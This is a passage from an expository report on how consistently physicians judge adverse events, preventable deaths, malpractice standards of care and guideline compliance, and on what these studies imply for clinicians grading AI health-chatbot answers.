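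Some physicians were much more likely than others to attribute harm to medical care. After Localio and colleagues adjusted for differences in the records each physician reviewed, the share of records in which a physician found at least slight evidence of an adverse event still ranged from 9.9% to 43.7%. Agreement tended to be better among physicians with more experience reviewing records.

*Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating* (Forster, Taljaard and colleagues, 2012) needed no such adjustment, because all 30 of its physicians rated the same 319 cases, which were short reports of patients who had done badly after leaving hospital. The strictest physician blamed care in 218 cases and the most lenient in 22. The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26, with a range of −0.07 to 0.62. All 30 physicians agreed that care was not to blame in seven cases, but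 there was no case in which all 30 blamed it. The researchers found no statistically significant link between how severely a physician rated and the physician's country, years since graduation, experience of peer review, history of lawsuits or attitude to medical error.

A study of hospitals in Utah and Colorado raised similar doubts. *Incidence and Types of Adverse Events and Negligent Care* sampled 15,000 discharges from 1992, and a single physician read each record that had a trigger. AHRQ PSNet's *Incidence and types of adverse events and negligent care* reports adverse events in 2.9% of admissions, with about 30% of those events negligent. Thomas and colleagues (2002) later tested the method by having physicians review 500 of the patients' records. California Healthline's *New Study Questions Results of 1999 Institute of Medicine Report* says the number of errors fell when three reviewers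 had to find the error and be highly confident about it.

The Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, relied on the New York study and the Utah and Colorado study in 1999 to estimate that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 Americans a year. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* criticizes that estimate. It accepts the rates of adverse events but objects that the studies did not define preventable events or formally test whether reviewers could identify them reliably.

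Reviewers in other countries did about as well at identifying adverse events. De Vries, Ramrattan and colleagues (2008), in *The incidence and nature of in-hospital adverse events*, compared eight two-stage studies from five countries, covering 74,485 records. Kappa for adverse events was 0.40 in Utah and Colorado and mostly between 0.45 and 0.61 elsewhere, with one small British study at 0.76. But Goldman's 1992 review of peer assessment concluded that physicians agreed about the quality of care only slightly more often than chance. That conclusion fits the Harvard figure for negligence better than the one for adverse events.

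The rates of adverse events varied far more, from 3.2% of patients in Utah and Colorado to 16.6% in Australia. The Australian and New Zealand studies had the highest rates and were the only ones known to have counted an event if the physician's confidence was 2 or more, while the others required 4. The studies also differed in which events they included, so the cut-off doesn't explain the whole difference. But the rate of harm a study reports does depend on how sure a reviewer must be before counting something as harm.

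### From what happened to what should have been done

In the Harvard study, the fall in kappa from 0.61 for injury to 0.24 for negligence suggests that physicians agree more easily on what happened than on what should have been done. But negligence was also much rarer than injury, which tends to lower kappa, so the fall does not prove this.

*Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible* (Klein, Rennenberg and colleagues, 2018) provides a better test. A committee of specialists at a Dutch university hospital reviewed the records of 50 patients who had died, then reviewed them again some years later without access to its earlier conclusions. In both reviews, one specialist studied each record and presented it to at least three colleagues, and the committee decided together. It found adverse events in 25 records the first time and 28 the second, with 22 in common (kappa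 0.64).

For preventability, kappa was 0.32. Of the 23 events compared, the committee had first judged 17 preventable, and on second review it reversed seven of those judgments. Skew can't explain the low kappa, because the second verdicts were split almost evenly between preventable and not preventable. Klein and colleagues think agreement may be low because preventability has no clear definition. Under their own definition, an event was preventable if, in retrospect, "certain measures" could have prevented it, and a reviewer who knows that the patient died can nearly always think of such a measure.

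Localio and colleagues also found that physicians agreed most about wound infections and least about failures to diagnose or treat. Reviewers can see a wound infection in the record, but to count a missed diagnosis as an injury they have to compare the care given with the care the patient should have had.

In a study of harm from medicines, reviewers agreed less when they had to say how sure they were that the harm was preventable. In *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* (Woo, Cragg and colleagues, 2018), a pharmacist and a physician independently assessed 1,356 adverse drug events in Canadian emergency departments, using three definitions of preventability based on best practice, errors and a fixed series of questions. Kappa was 0.53 to 0.55 for whether an event was preventable at all, but 0.33, 0.30 and 0.40 for whether it was "definitely"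 or "probably" preventable.

Skew probably explains some of this fall. Under the best-practice definition, only 87 of the 869 preventable events were "definitely" preventable. But under the fixed questions about two thirds were, and kappa was still only 0.40.

Researchers also sat in on the reviewers' discussions. Reviewers disagreed about what best practice was and whether to attribute a failure to the patient who skipped doses, the prescriber, or a health system that had not passed on information. They were reluctant to say "definitely" without knowing how often someone had monitored the patient or why earlier clinicians had chosen the treatment. For example, some patients taking warfarin, which slows blood clotting, arrived with a test result outside the safe range. Reviewers accepted the result, but a passing illness could have caused it, in which case nobody could have predicted it.

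De Vries and colleagues list one exception to this pattern, a Canadian study of 3,745 hospital records in which physicians agreed better on preventability (kappa 0.69) than on whether care had caused the injury (0.45). Reviewers judge preventability only after accepting that an adverse event occurred, which removes the most doubtful cases. That may not explain the higher agreement, because Klein and colleagues' committee followed the same order and agreed less on preventability.

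In another exception, the committee's verdicts on preventability were as consistent as its verdicts on adverse events when the same specialist presented a case both times. When a different specialist presented it the second time, the preventability verdicts were hardly more consistent than chance.

| Study | Kappa: did care cause harm? | Kappa: should care have been better? |
|---|---|---|
| Brennan and colleagues, New York | 0.61 | 0.24 (negligence) |
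| Klein and colleagues, all cases | 0.64 | 0.32 (preventability) |
| Same presenter both times | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| Different presenter | 0.66 | 0.03 |
| Canadian study in de Vries and colleagues | 0.45 | 0.69 (preventability) |

The preventability figures for the two kinds of presenter are each based on about a dozen events, and their confidence intervals overlap. Still, they suggest that a specialist may have a fairly stable idea of what was preventable, but one that colleagues do not share.

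Woo and colleagues' first result is also better than the pattern would predict. Their kappa for preventability was about 0.55, which is typical of other studies' kappas for adverse events. Their best-practice definition may have helped because it named particular failures that a reviewer can look for in the record, such as a wrong dose for the patient's kidney function or a drug given despite a known allergy.

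Agreement often falls, but not always, and the fall seems to depend on how much of the standard reviewers have to set themselves. Physicians grading AI answers without a guideline often have to set much of it.

Studies in this field can still check reliability on very few records. Gutierrez-Mendoza, Manias and Nicholson (2026), in *Prevalence of Adverse Events in Mexico Using the Institute for Healthcare Improvement*, report that 36.6% of patients discharged from three hospitals had had an adverse event, and that 72.8% of those patients' events were preventable. One physician reviewed all 3,354 records. A nurse independently checked 35 of them and agreed on 30, with a kappa of 0.59. The tool they used includes milder injuries than the Harvard study did, which explains some of the high rate. Its instructions don't recommend judging preventability.

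### Preventable deaths

To judge whether a death was preventable, a reviewer has to imagine how long the patient would have lived with better care. Hayward and Hofer (2001) had physicians judge 111 deaths at seven US veterans' hospitals, excluding patients admitted for comfort care. The physicians rated about 6% of the deaths as preventable. The share was far lower after Hayward and Hofer adjusted for disagreement between reviewers and left out patients who would probably have died within three months anyway.

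The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation's newsletter (2001) published a sceptical reply. Its author suspected that years of publicity about medical error had made reviewers defensive, and pointed out that 6% was close to the Harvard study's 8%. Defensiveness could have lowered the ratings. But the similar percentages are weak evidence that either is right, since two groups of reviewers can make the same kind of error at about the same rate.

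*Reviewing deaths in British and US hospitals* (Manaseki-Holland, Lilford and colleagues, 2016) reanalysed the ratings of these American deaths together with those of 191 deaths in England and Wales. Reviewers rated each death on a five-point scale, from definitely preventable to definitely not, and as a percentage. The reliability of a single review was 0.27 in the British data and about 0.23 in the American. On the British five-point scale, differences between deaths accounted for 27% of the variation in ratings, steady differences in reviewers' severity for 14%, and inconsistency from one review to the next for 58%. The percentage scale was no more reliable. At a reliability of 0.25 per review, reaching 0.80 for a single death would take 12 independent reviews.

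Reviewers called the death "probably" or "definitely" preventable in 9.3% of British reviews and 8.6% of American ones. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how a typical reviewer would judge each death, without the effects of individual reviewers' severity and inconsistency. By this estimate, fewer than 1% of deaths were more likely than not to have been preventable.

The adjustment makes such a difference because most deaths get low ratings. The median British rating was 10%, and half of all ratings fell between 3% and 28%. Removing the noise left the median at about 11% but narrowed the range for the middle half of deaths to between 7% and 18%. A death that most physicians would rate at 15% occasionally gets 60% from one of them. Because so many deaths are like this, the stray high ratings outnumber the deaths that most physicians would rate that high.

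The figure of less than 1% is still based on physicians' opinions and doesn't measure how many patients would have lived. Manaseki-Holland and colleagues doubt that physicians can estimate such probabilities, and cite evidence that physicians judge care more harshly when the outcome is bad. They would rather ask reviewers how good the care was.

Kobewka, van Walraven and colleagues (2017), in *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, reached a less tidy result. Four physicians rated each of 480 deaths at an Ottawa hospital from 0 to 100. Four fifths of the 1,920 ratings were exactly 0, and only 51 were above 50. The reliability of a single reviewer was 0.14. (The paper gives 0.68 for the average of four, but the Spearman-Brown formula gives 0.39, so the higher figure needs caution.)

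The researchers then used latent class analysis, which assumes that each death belongs to one of two hidden groups and finds the groups that best explain the pattern of ratings. The smaller group contained 8.4% of the deaths. The researchers called these deaths only "possibly preventable", because any one physician still had a 50% chance of rating a death in this group 25 or less. There were only four cases in which the reviewers thought both that the hospital could have helped to prevent the death and that the patient would probably have been alive three months later.

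### Why rare harms are easily overcounted

The problem with counting preventable deaths applies to any rare harm, including harmful answers from an AI model. Suppose physicians review 10,000 answers, of which 200 (2%) are harmful. They correctly flag 160 of these (80%) and wrongly flag 490 of the 9,800 harmless answers (5%). In total they flag 650 answers, or 6.5%, which is more than three times the true share. Only about a quarter of the flagged answers are harmful.

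These error rates are plausible. Two physicians who made such errors independently would agree on 90% of the answers, with a kappa of 0.18, which is close to how often the two Harvard teams agreed on negligence (93% of records, with a kappa of 0.24).

The physician reviewers in Forster and colleagues' study seem to have made more errors. The researchers used latent class analysis to estimate that an average reviewer caught 64% of true adverse events and wrongly flagged 17% of the other cases. If reviewers with those error rates looked for a harm present in 2% of answers, they would flag about 18% of them, and only 7% of those flagged would be harmful. AI answers may be easier to judge than the cases in that study, which all involved patients who had poor outcomes.

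The estimates also assume that reviewers make their errors independently. According to the same model, a case was over 99% likely to be a true adverse event if 14 of the 30 physicians said so, even though most of them disagreed. This is because only about five would be expected to flag a harmless case by mistake. If a misleading detail in the report could lead many physicians to make the same mistake, 14 votes would be much weaker evidence.

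Unreliable review does not always inflate the count. Kobewka and colleagues warn that poor agreement exaggerates the number of preventable deaths, but by their own model a single reviewer gave a rating above 50 to only 25% of the "possibly preventable" deaths and to 0.6% of the others. One reviewer would therefore have flagged about 2.7% of deaths, well below the 8.4% in the group. Errors inflate the count when false alarms outnumber misses, which happens when:

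true share < false-alarm rate / (false-alarm rate + miss rate)

If reviewers have a 5% false-alarm rate and miss 20% of harms, any harm that occurs in fewer than 20% of cases (0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20)) will look more common than it is.

False alarms also make improvement harder to see. If a new model halves the share of harmful answers from 2% to 1%, the same physicians will flag 5.75% of its answers instead of 6.5%, a fall of only about 12%. They would still flag 5% of the answers from a model that never gave a harmful one.

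A developer who knows the error rates can correct the count:

true share = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (share of harms caught − false-alarm rate)

In the example, this gives (0.065 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.02, or 2%, which is the correct figure. But a small error in the false-alarm rate changes the estimate substantially. If the developer believes the rate is 4%, the estimate rises to 3.3%, and if the developer believes it is 6%, the estimate falls to 0.7%. Measuring the rate that precisely requires a large set of answers already known to be harmless, which is hard to build without an answer key.

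Screening the answers first, as nurses screen hospital records, gives physicians fewer harmless answers to flag by mistake. Suppose the screen passes on 89% of the harmful answers and a quarter of the harmless ones. The Harvard analysts caught the same share, 89%, of the records that needed a closer look. Physicians then read 178 harmful and 2,450 harmless answers instead of all 10,000. At the same error rates, they flag about 265, of which 54% are harmful. But 58 of the 200 harmful answers are missed, compared with 40 without the screen. The harmless answers that set off the screen may also be harder to judge than the rest. If physicians wrongly flag 10% of them instead of 5%, only 37% of the flagged answers are harmful.

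## Judging the standard of care in malpractice claims

To win a malpractice case, a patient has to show that a physician's care fell below the standard of care, the level of skill and caution that the law requires of physicians. Courts rely on other physicians to judge whether it did. The two Harvard teams agreed poorly (kappa 0.24) when they made a similar judgment about negligence. In court, however, each side hires its own expert.

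### What the law asks

Under the traditional American rule, the standard of care is what physicians customarily do. Peters (2024), in *Modernizing the Medical Malpractice Standard of Care*, explains that the rule rests partly on a belief that jurors should not be able to call a widespread medical practice negligent, and partly on trust that physicians will put patients before their own income. In most other trades, a court can find that a whole industry was careless.

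Peters points out that experts testifying about custom usually don't know what share of physicians would, for example, order a scan, and that patients vary so much that there is often no prevailing practice to describe. In many courts, experts simply say whether the care was acceptable.

Customary care can also be poor. Fifteen years after a major study showed that strict control of blood sugar reduces the complications of diabetes, only one in four patients was getting the recommended number of tests each year. By 2000, about 40% of states had moved from custom to a standard based on what a reasonable physician would have done. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law influence US courts, followed in 2024 with a standard based on what similar clinicians regard as competent in similar circumstances. *A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (2025) notes that under this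 standard juries could override custom, but that many courts will keep relying on it for now. Physicians may prefer the customary standard to the reasonable-physician standard, as those in a focus group described in *Determining the standard of care in medical malpractice* (2002) did.

For the feverish ten-week-old, the customary standard depends on how many doctors on a night telephone line would tell the parent to come in. The newer standard depends on whether those doctors consider "wait until morning" competent advice, and a doctor could say it isn't while admitting that colleagues often give it. Under either standard, the expert has to estimate what other physicians do or think, usually with little to go on except their own opinion. Clinicians who grade AI answers as "acceptable" or "unacceptable" have the same problem if nobody tells them whether to compare the answer with what doctors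 usually say or with what doctors ought to say.

### How often neutral reviewers agree

Experts in court disagree partly because lawyers choose them for their opinions. Posner, Caplan and Cheney (1996), in *Variation in Expert Opinion in Medical Malpractice Review*, removed that incentive by giving 103 malpractice claims to 30 anesthesiologists who were not working for either side. Reviewers of the same claim agreed on whether the care was appropriate in 62% of claims, with a kappa of 0.37. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 40%. Neutral experts still disagreed on 38% of claims, so partisanship can't be the only reason experts contradict each other. Peters puts the typical rate of disagreement between physician reviewers at 25% to 30%.

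An earlier study, *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), seems much more encouraging. In it, 42 anesthesiologists used a standardized form of review to assess 48 reports of mishaps from a national database. They agreed on whether care was appropriate, whether someone had made an error and whether better monitoring would have prevented the mishap. The researchers saw this agreement as a highly favourable basis for developing recognized standards of care.

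But they reported the agreement as P < 0.0001, which means only that it was very unlikely to be due to chance. With so many reviewers, even very weak agreement can produce a P value that low. If all 42 had read all 48 reports and used two grades equally often, a kappa of about 0.02 would have been enough. The standardized review may well have helped, but the P value is not evidence that these reviewers agreed more than the ones in 1996.

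In *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation* (Studdert, Mello and colleagues, 2006), physicians reviewed 1,452 closed claims from five US insurers. A second physician, who did not know the first one's verdict, reviewed about a tenth of them again. In these 148 pairs of reviews, kappa was 0.78 for whether the patient had been injured and 0.63 for whether an error had caused the injury. If each reviewer found errors in 63% of claims, the study's overall rate, a kappa of 0.63 corresponds to agreement on about 83% of claims.

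Several parts of the design could explain the higher figure. The reviewers had a day's training and a detailed manual, worked on claims from their own broad field, and spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file. Before giving a verdict, they considered 17 factors that might have contributed to the injury. They were asked to judge "error", meaning choosing the wrong plan or failing to carry out the right one, and were told that this was not the same as negligence. But Studdert and colleagues admit that experts have trouble explaining the difference.

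The reviewers may also have agreed because they could see whether the insurer had paid the patient. The researchers could not remove this information from the files, so they told the reviewers to ignore it. Insurers had paid 84% of the claims in which reviewers were virtually certain of an error and 19% of those with little or no evidence of one. This could mean that insurers usually recognized errors or that the payments swayed the reviewers. If two reviewers both lean towards the insurer's decision, they will agree more often without being any more accurate.

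The difference between the studies may not even be real, because the 95% confidence interval for the kappa of 0.63 runs from 0.12 to 0.74. The differences between types of claim are more informative, although each kappa comes from only part of the 148 pairs:

| Type of claim | Kappa for error | Kappa without close calls |
|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Medication | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| Obstetrics | 0.56 | 0.67 |
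| Missed or delayed diagnosis | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| All types | 0.63 | 0.80 |

Reviewers agreed least about diagnosis, as in the New York hospital records. This is a problem for grading health chatbots, because people often ask them what a symptom might mean and how soon to see a doctor. Answers to those questions have more in common with diagnosis claims than with surgical ones.

The last column leaves out the claims that the first reviewer considered a close call, about a quarter of the total. Kappa rises for every type, so one reviewer's doubt was a useful sign that another might disagree, and this sign is lost when reviewers record only a pass or fail.

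### When reviewers know how the patient fared

Reviewers of malpractice claims nearly always know that something went wrong. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested whether this changes their view of the care. They took 21 real cases in which patients were injured, temporarily or permanently, after anesthesia. For each case they wrote a second version that was identical except that a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary.

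Researchers paired 21 cases with altered versions in which a temporary injury became permanent or a permanent one became temporary. They randomly divided the original and altered cases into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anesthesiologists who did not know the study's purpose. The reviewers rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge, using their own idea of reasonable and prudent practice. In 15 of the 21 pairs, they rated the care significantly worse when the injury was more severe. Changing a temporary injury to a permanent one lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by 31 percentage points, and the reverse change raised it by 28 points.

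AHRQ PSNet's *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (2011) summarizes this effect by saying that a severe outcome made reviewers about 30% more likely to call the care substandard. The increase could be much larger. If 70% of reviewers approved of the care when the injury was temporary, a 31-point drop would leave 39% approving, and the share who did not approve would roughly double, from 30% to 61%.

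Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. A physician has to decide without knowing the outcome, so the same decision on the same information deserves the same rating. In experiments by Baron and Hershey (1988), people rated the thinking behind medical and financial decisions more highly when the results were good, even though they knew everything relevant that the decision maker had known. The participants who were asked said that results should not count, but their ratings still depended on them.

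Caplan and colleagues compared two bad outcomes, so their results don't tell us how reviewers would have rated the care without knowing the outcome. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome*, filled this gap by randomly giving 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners a good outcome, a bad outcome or none for each of four cases. For a headache case with excellent care, the outcome made no significant difference. For the other three, it changed how many physicians rated the care as adequate:

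| Case and intended quality of care | Good outcome | No outcome given | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain, good | 88% | 84% | 44% |
| Trauma, below average | 43% | 31% | 9% |
| Chest pain, poor | 24% | 8% | 5% |

In the abdominal pain case, a bad outcome nearly halved approval of good care, while a good outcome made little difference. In the chest pain case, a good outcome seems to have made some physicians forgive poor care. Hiding only the bad outcomes would therefore not fully prevent outcomes from influencing physicians' judgments.

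Part of the reason may be that physicians thought the danger was easier to foresee once they knew the outcome was bad. They put the chance of a bad outcome in the abdominal pain case at 15% when they weren't told what had happened and 32% when they knew it had gone badly. One bad outcome is some evidence that such patients are at higher risk than they seem, but hardly enough to justify doubling the estimate.

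Outcome bias can also make reviewers agree more. In the trauma case, 31% of physicians who weren't told an outcome rated the care as adequate, so two of them picked at random would agree about 57% of the time (0.31² + 0.69²). Among those told of a bad outcome, 9% rated it as adequate, and two of them would agree about 84% of the time. The higher agreement would look like an improvement, although the physicians had learned nothing about the quality of the care.

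Knowing the final diagnosis can also change how clinicians score the same reasoning. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025) had 62 supervisors of trainee general practitioners score the reasoning in six cases that each had two plausible diagnoses. In one case, a trainee treated a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient recovered on antibiotics in one version and got worse because of a clot in the other. Across the six cases, the average score was 6.26 out of 10 when the trainee's diagnosis turned out to be right and 5.25 when it was wrong. The pass mark in the Netherlands is 6, so on average the same reasoning passed or failed depending on the final diagnosis. The supervisors then wrote feedback and scored the trainees again, but this did not change the scores.

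Expertise may slightly reduce the influence of a patient's outcome on judgments of staff. Lea, Budworth and colleagues (2025), in *Investigators are human too*, asked 212 people about hospital incidents and varied the harm to the patient. Average ratings of how responsible the staff were rose only from 2.99 to 3.25 on a five-point scale when the patient died instead of suffering little or no harm. The effect was smaller, but still present, among the 41 participants with expertise in patient safety. All participants also read the findings of an investigation, which may have reduced the outcome's influence.

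Clinicians who grade AI answers should therefore not see the final diagnosis or what happened to the patient while they judge whether the advice was reasonable. The model had only the user's message and the answers to any questions it asked. Telling graders to ignore the outcome, or asking them to reconsider their grades afterwards, is unlikely to be enough. A commentary from AHRQ PSNet also recommends hiding the outcome from reviewers of diagnostic mistakes while they assess how clinicians provided the care. This is easier with AI answers than with hospital records, which usually make the outcome obvious.

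Outcome bias can distort training of DeepSeek's kind, which compares 16 answers about the same patient. If clinicians grade all 16 more severely by the same amount, the shift cancels out, but knowing the outcome affects some answers' grades more than others. If the breathless patient turns out to have had a clot, answers that mentioned a clot gain over answers that only mentioned pneumonia. If the patient had pneumonia, a sensible warning about clots may look alarmist. Training then partly rewards the model for guessing right. If developers take many of their cases from published reports or lawsuits, where things went badly more often than usual, the model could learn to send too many people to hospital.

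Graders do need the final diagnosis when the task is to name it, as in the *New England Journal of Medicine* puzzles. They can grade the advice first and see the diagnosis only when they score accuracy.

### Asking a random sample of physicians

A court could survey physicians directly if expert witnesses don't know how their colleagues practise. Relias Media's *Physician surveys could be used in malpractice cases* describes a study in which University of Iowa researchers sent one-page summaries of malpractice cases, with quotes from the opposing experts, to randomly chosen physicians in the state. Of 350 family physicians in the community, 219 replied. In three closed cases, 47%, 78% and 88% of the family physicians said they would have decided differently from the defendant about referring the patient to a specialist. In each case, at least 65% disagreed with one of the expert witnesses.

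The 65% figure is less damning than it sounds, because when two experts flatly contradict each other, at least half of the physicians who take a side must disagree with the less popular expert. It means opinion was split about two to one. The range from 47% to 88% is more useful because it separates a case that divided the profession from one in which the defendant was clearly unusual. In court, both could look like one expert against another.

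Graber, Hartz and colleagues (2005), in *An Alternative Method of Determining Standard of Care*, tried the method in an ongoing case at the request of the patient's lawyer. A 35-year-old woman with severe abdominal pain had died in hospital of a perforated ulcer after her physician admitted her with a diagnosis of gastroenteritis and constipation. The researchers summarized her records up to a few hours before her death, without revealing the outcome. They sent the summary to 20 randomly chosen physicians who practised in towns similar in size to the defendant's, and 18 replied. Sixteen rated the care as below standard, and all 18 would have ordered a scan or asked for a surgeon's opinion when she was admitted. All 16 academic physicians who took part also rated the care as below standard. The defence then asked to mediate a settlement, which the patient's lawyer attributed partly to the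 survey.

If only one physician in five would defend a decision, a lawyer who interviews ten still has an 89% chance of finding at least one who would (1 − 0.8¹⁰). An expert's support for the defendant is therefore little evidence of how common the view is. The expert may not know how common it is either. Graber and colleagues cite a finding that 64% of community physicians with unorthodox views thought those views were mainstream. Using the distribution of opinion in a random sample of physicians avoids both problems, because the lawyer doesn't choose who is asked and no one has to guess what others think.

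Patients' lawyers worry that physicians will protect one another. The results in the live case suggest that this bias is limited, at least when the care is very poor. The two physicians who defended the care also seem to have misread the case. One gave the care the top rating and would have recommended a psychiatrist for pain management and a drug for irritable bowel syndrome.

Small samples are a more serious problem because they make the survey imprecise, most of all in the divided cases where a court most needs help. With 16 out of 18 physicians critical, the true share among similar physicians could plausibly be from about 67% to 97%, which is still a clear majority. But if nine had been critical, the true share could have been well above or below half.

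Everyone in the sample also reads the same summary. In the abdominal pain case, it mentioned that no physician had written progress notes on the second day. This was relevant, but whoever chooses such details can influence all the replies in the same direction. A summary also doesn't help when the two sides dispute the facts or when the question is whether a surgeon operated skilfully. By contrast, an expert who has read the whole file can answer questions about it in court.

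Another objection is that the majority does not always set the legal standard. Some courts accept a second school of thought even if most physicians reject it. Peters also quotes the physician David Eddy's warning that measuring practice to define the standard could establish "an inappropriate practice as the standard of care". Graber and colleagues partly avoid this problem by asking both what physicians would have done and how good they thought the care was. The second question fits the newer legal standard better, but outcomes distort that kind of rating. The researchers say that outcomes influenced ratings in the earlier Iowa cases much less than the defendant's decisions did, though this rests on only a few cases.

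The same argument supports keeping the spread of clinicians' opinions in AI training data instead of a single verdict, but cost limits how much of this developers can do. The physicians in the live case received $50 each, or $900 for 18 replies, which is cheap for a lawsuit. At that rate, having 18 physicians compare each of Lyu and colleagues' 7,034 pairs of answers would cost about $6.3 million, although comparing two short answers should take less time than reviewing a hospital stay.

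## Checking care against written guidelines

Expert witnesses and surveyed physicians judge a case by their own ideas of acceptable care. In a guideline audit, a committee turns recommendations into explicit criteria before anyone opens a record, and trained staff, usually nurses, then mark each criterion as met or not met. A rubric for AI answers has the same form, so audits give some idea of how consistently people can apply such a rubric.

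### Turning a guideline into a criterion

CareTrack Kids audited the care that Australian children received for 17 common conditions in 2012 and 2013. *Management of fever in Australian children* (Holt, White and colleagues, 2020) describes how researchers wrote the audit's questions on fever. They collected five guidelines from Britain, the US and Australia and extracted 87 recommendations. They put 39 of these to reviewers and kept 13, dropping any that seemed inappropriate, unimportant, impractical to audit or already covered. They then turned the 13 into 47 yes-or-no questions, called indicators.

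An indicator has to specify which patients it covers, what someone must do, by when, and what counts as evidence that they did it. For the parent with the feverish ten-week-old, NICE's guideline supplies most of this, but a rater still has decisions to make:

| Part | Wording for the fever example | What the rater still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Who is eligible | Baby under three months with a temperature of 38 °C or higher and no immediate threat to life | Does "she feels burning hot" count as a temperature? Does a vaccination that morning exempt the baby? |
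| Action | The reply tells the parent to have the baby assessed in person | Is "call your doctor" enough? Is "consider going in"? |
| Deadline | Within two hours | Does "tonight" meet it? |
| Evidence | The instruction appears in the reply | Does it still count if the next paragraph says that most fevers are harmless? |

A manual can settle each of these, for example with a rule that "now" passes and "tonight" fails. But someone has to choose those definitions, and the next reply may use a phrase the manual doesn't cover. The whole table also depends on the rubric writer's decision to hold a chatbot to the two-hour rule. That seems reasonable, but NICE wrote the rule for health professionals who assess a child remotely.

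Small differences in wording can change which patients are covered. NICE's threshold is 38 °C or higher, while the Australian indicators cover fevers over 38 °C, so only NICE's includes a baby at exactly 38.0 °C.

Missing evidence is a bigger problem when checking hospital records than when checking AI answers. If a record doesn't mention travel, the doctor may not have asked, or may have asked, heard "no" and written nothing. Holt and colleagues couldn't tell these cases apart. This may partly explain why documented care met 51% of the indicators for history and examination but 78% of those for tests, which leave a result in the record. A chatbot's advice is all in its text, so the rater can see all of it.

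Narrow criteria can also apply to too few cases to assess. The Australian indicator closest to the fever example was that doctors should refer feverish infants up to three months old to hospital. It applied to only five visits, too few for the researchers to report a result.

### How often auditors agree

In *The Quality of Health Care Delivered to Adults in the United States* (2003), McGlynn, Asch and colleagues checked the records of 6,712 adults against 439 indicators. Physicians at the research organization RAND drafted the indicators from national guidelines and the medical literature. Panels of nine experts then rated each indicator's validity from 1 to 9, and the study used only those with a median rating of at least 7. Twenty nurses audited the records after two weeks of training and a test on a complex record. Their software made some of the classifications, such as whether a patient's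 readings amounted to high blood pressure.

The researchers tested agreement by having the records of a random 4% of participants, about 270 people, abstracted again. Average kappa was 0.83 for whether the patient had a condition, 0.76 for whether an indicator applied and 0.80 for whether the care met it.

CareTrack Australia, an audit of adult care in 2009 and 2010, adapted this method to 22 conditions and 522 indicators. Its surveyors agreed well on an invented test record but only moderately on real ones, which had inconsistent layouts and poor handwriting.

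Two later CareTrack audits reported how well nurses agreed on mock records. For CareTrack Kids, *The quality of preventive care for pre-school aged children* explains that several nurses could not feasibly read the same real records because practices were up to 3,000 km apart. *The quality of care delivered to residents in long-term care in Australia* gives agreement figures for three nurses who audited aged care in 2021 and 2022. If the adult audit is a guide, agreement on real records was probably lower.

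| Audit | Agreement test | Kappa: does the indicator apply? | Kappa: was it met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGlynn and colleagues | Real records, 4% sample | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| CareTrack Kids, overall | Mock records, six of nine nurses | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| CareTrack Kids, preventive care | Mock records, 42 decisions | 0.49 | 0.69 |
| CareTrack Aged | Mock records, three nurses | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Auditors use much of their judgment to decide whether an indicator applies to a patient. In the fever audit, software excluded 13,096 of 38,023 possible assessments because of the child's age or the setting. Nurses then excluded another 10,048, or 40% of the rest. Surveyors for CareTrack Australia were told to use their clinical judgment about eligibility, because no list could include every good reason to exempt a patient. Mistakes about eligibility would matter in training too, since a criterion that doesn't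 fit the patient penalizes a model for giving the right answer.

Raters can disagree even on simple items. In *A prospective evaluation of inter-rater agreement of routine medical records audits* (Mafra, Miraglia and colleagues, 2020), two or three staff at a large public hospital in São Paulo independently audited each of 239 records. They rated the record-keeping rather than the care, marking entries such as the medication history as adequate or inadequate. All the raters of a record agreed on 71.2% of 1,884 items. Agreement was lowest for secondary diagnoses, although the rule only required someone to record them at some point during the stay. A rater might need to search the whole record to be sure that nobody had.

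The raters met every three months to discuss their ratings. The odds of full agreement rose by 17% from one audit to the next and were 27% lower when a rater had missed the meeting. If agreement starts at 71%, cutting the odds by 27% lowers it to about 64%, which is a smaller drop than the "27% decrease in agreement" the paper describes. The study had no comparison group without meetings. Agreement tended to be higher on items with more "adequate" ratings (a correlation of 0.72), so skewed grades may account for some of the agreement.

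In *Impetus to change*, a study of Britain's national dementia audit, researchers watched staff enter the results. About half the forms needed checking with the person who had filled them in, so using a written form did not remove the need to interpret the answers.

The audits' kappas are mostly far above the 0.24 for negligence in the Harvard study, partly because the auditors' question is easier. A nurse only has to check the record for a blood culture, which the expert panel has already decided was necessary. The Harvard reviewers had to decide whether failing to take one was negligent. A kappa of 0.80 shows that nurses apply the panel's decision consistently, but not whether that decision was right.

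Guideline criteria also differ from customary care. Patients received 55% of recommended care in McGlynn and colleagues' study, 57% in CareTrack Australia and 60% in CareTrack Kids. Missing notes and justified exceptions explain some of the shortfall. Still, training a model on such criteria would hold it to a standard that ordinary care, as documented, met only a little over half the time.

### Checklists and overall judgment

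The fairest way to test fixed criteria is to have reviewers judge the same records with and without them. *Two-epoch cross-sectional case record review protocol comparing quality of care*, the plan for a study of weekend hospital care, says that reviewers generally agree more when they use fixed criteria than when they judge without them (implicit review). But critics object that fixed criteria miss subtler aspects of care and that the result depends on the choice of criteria.

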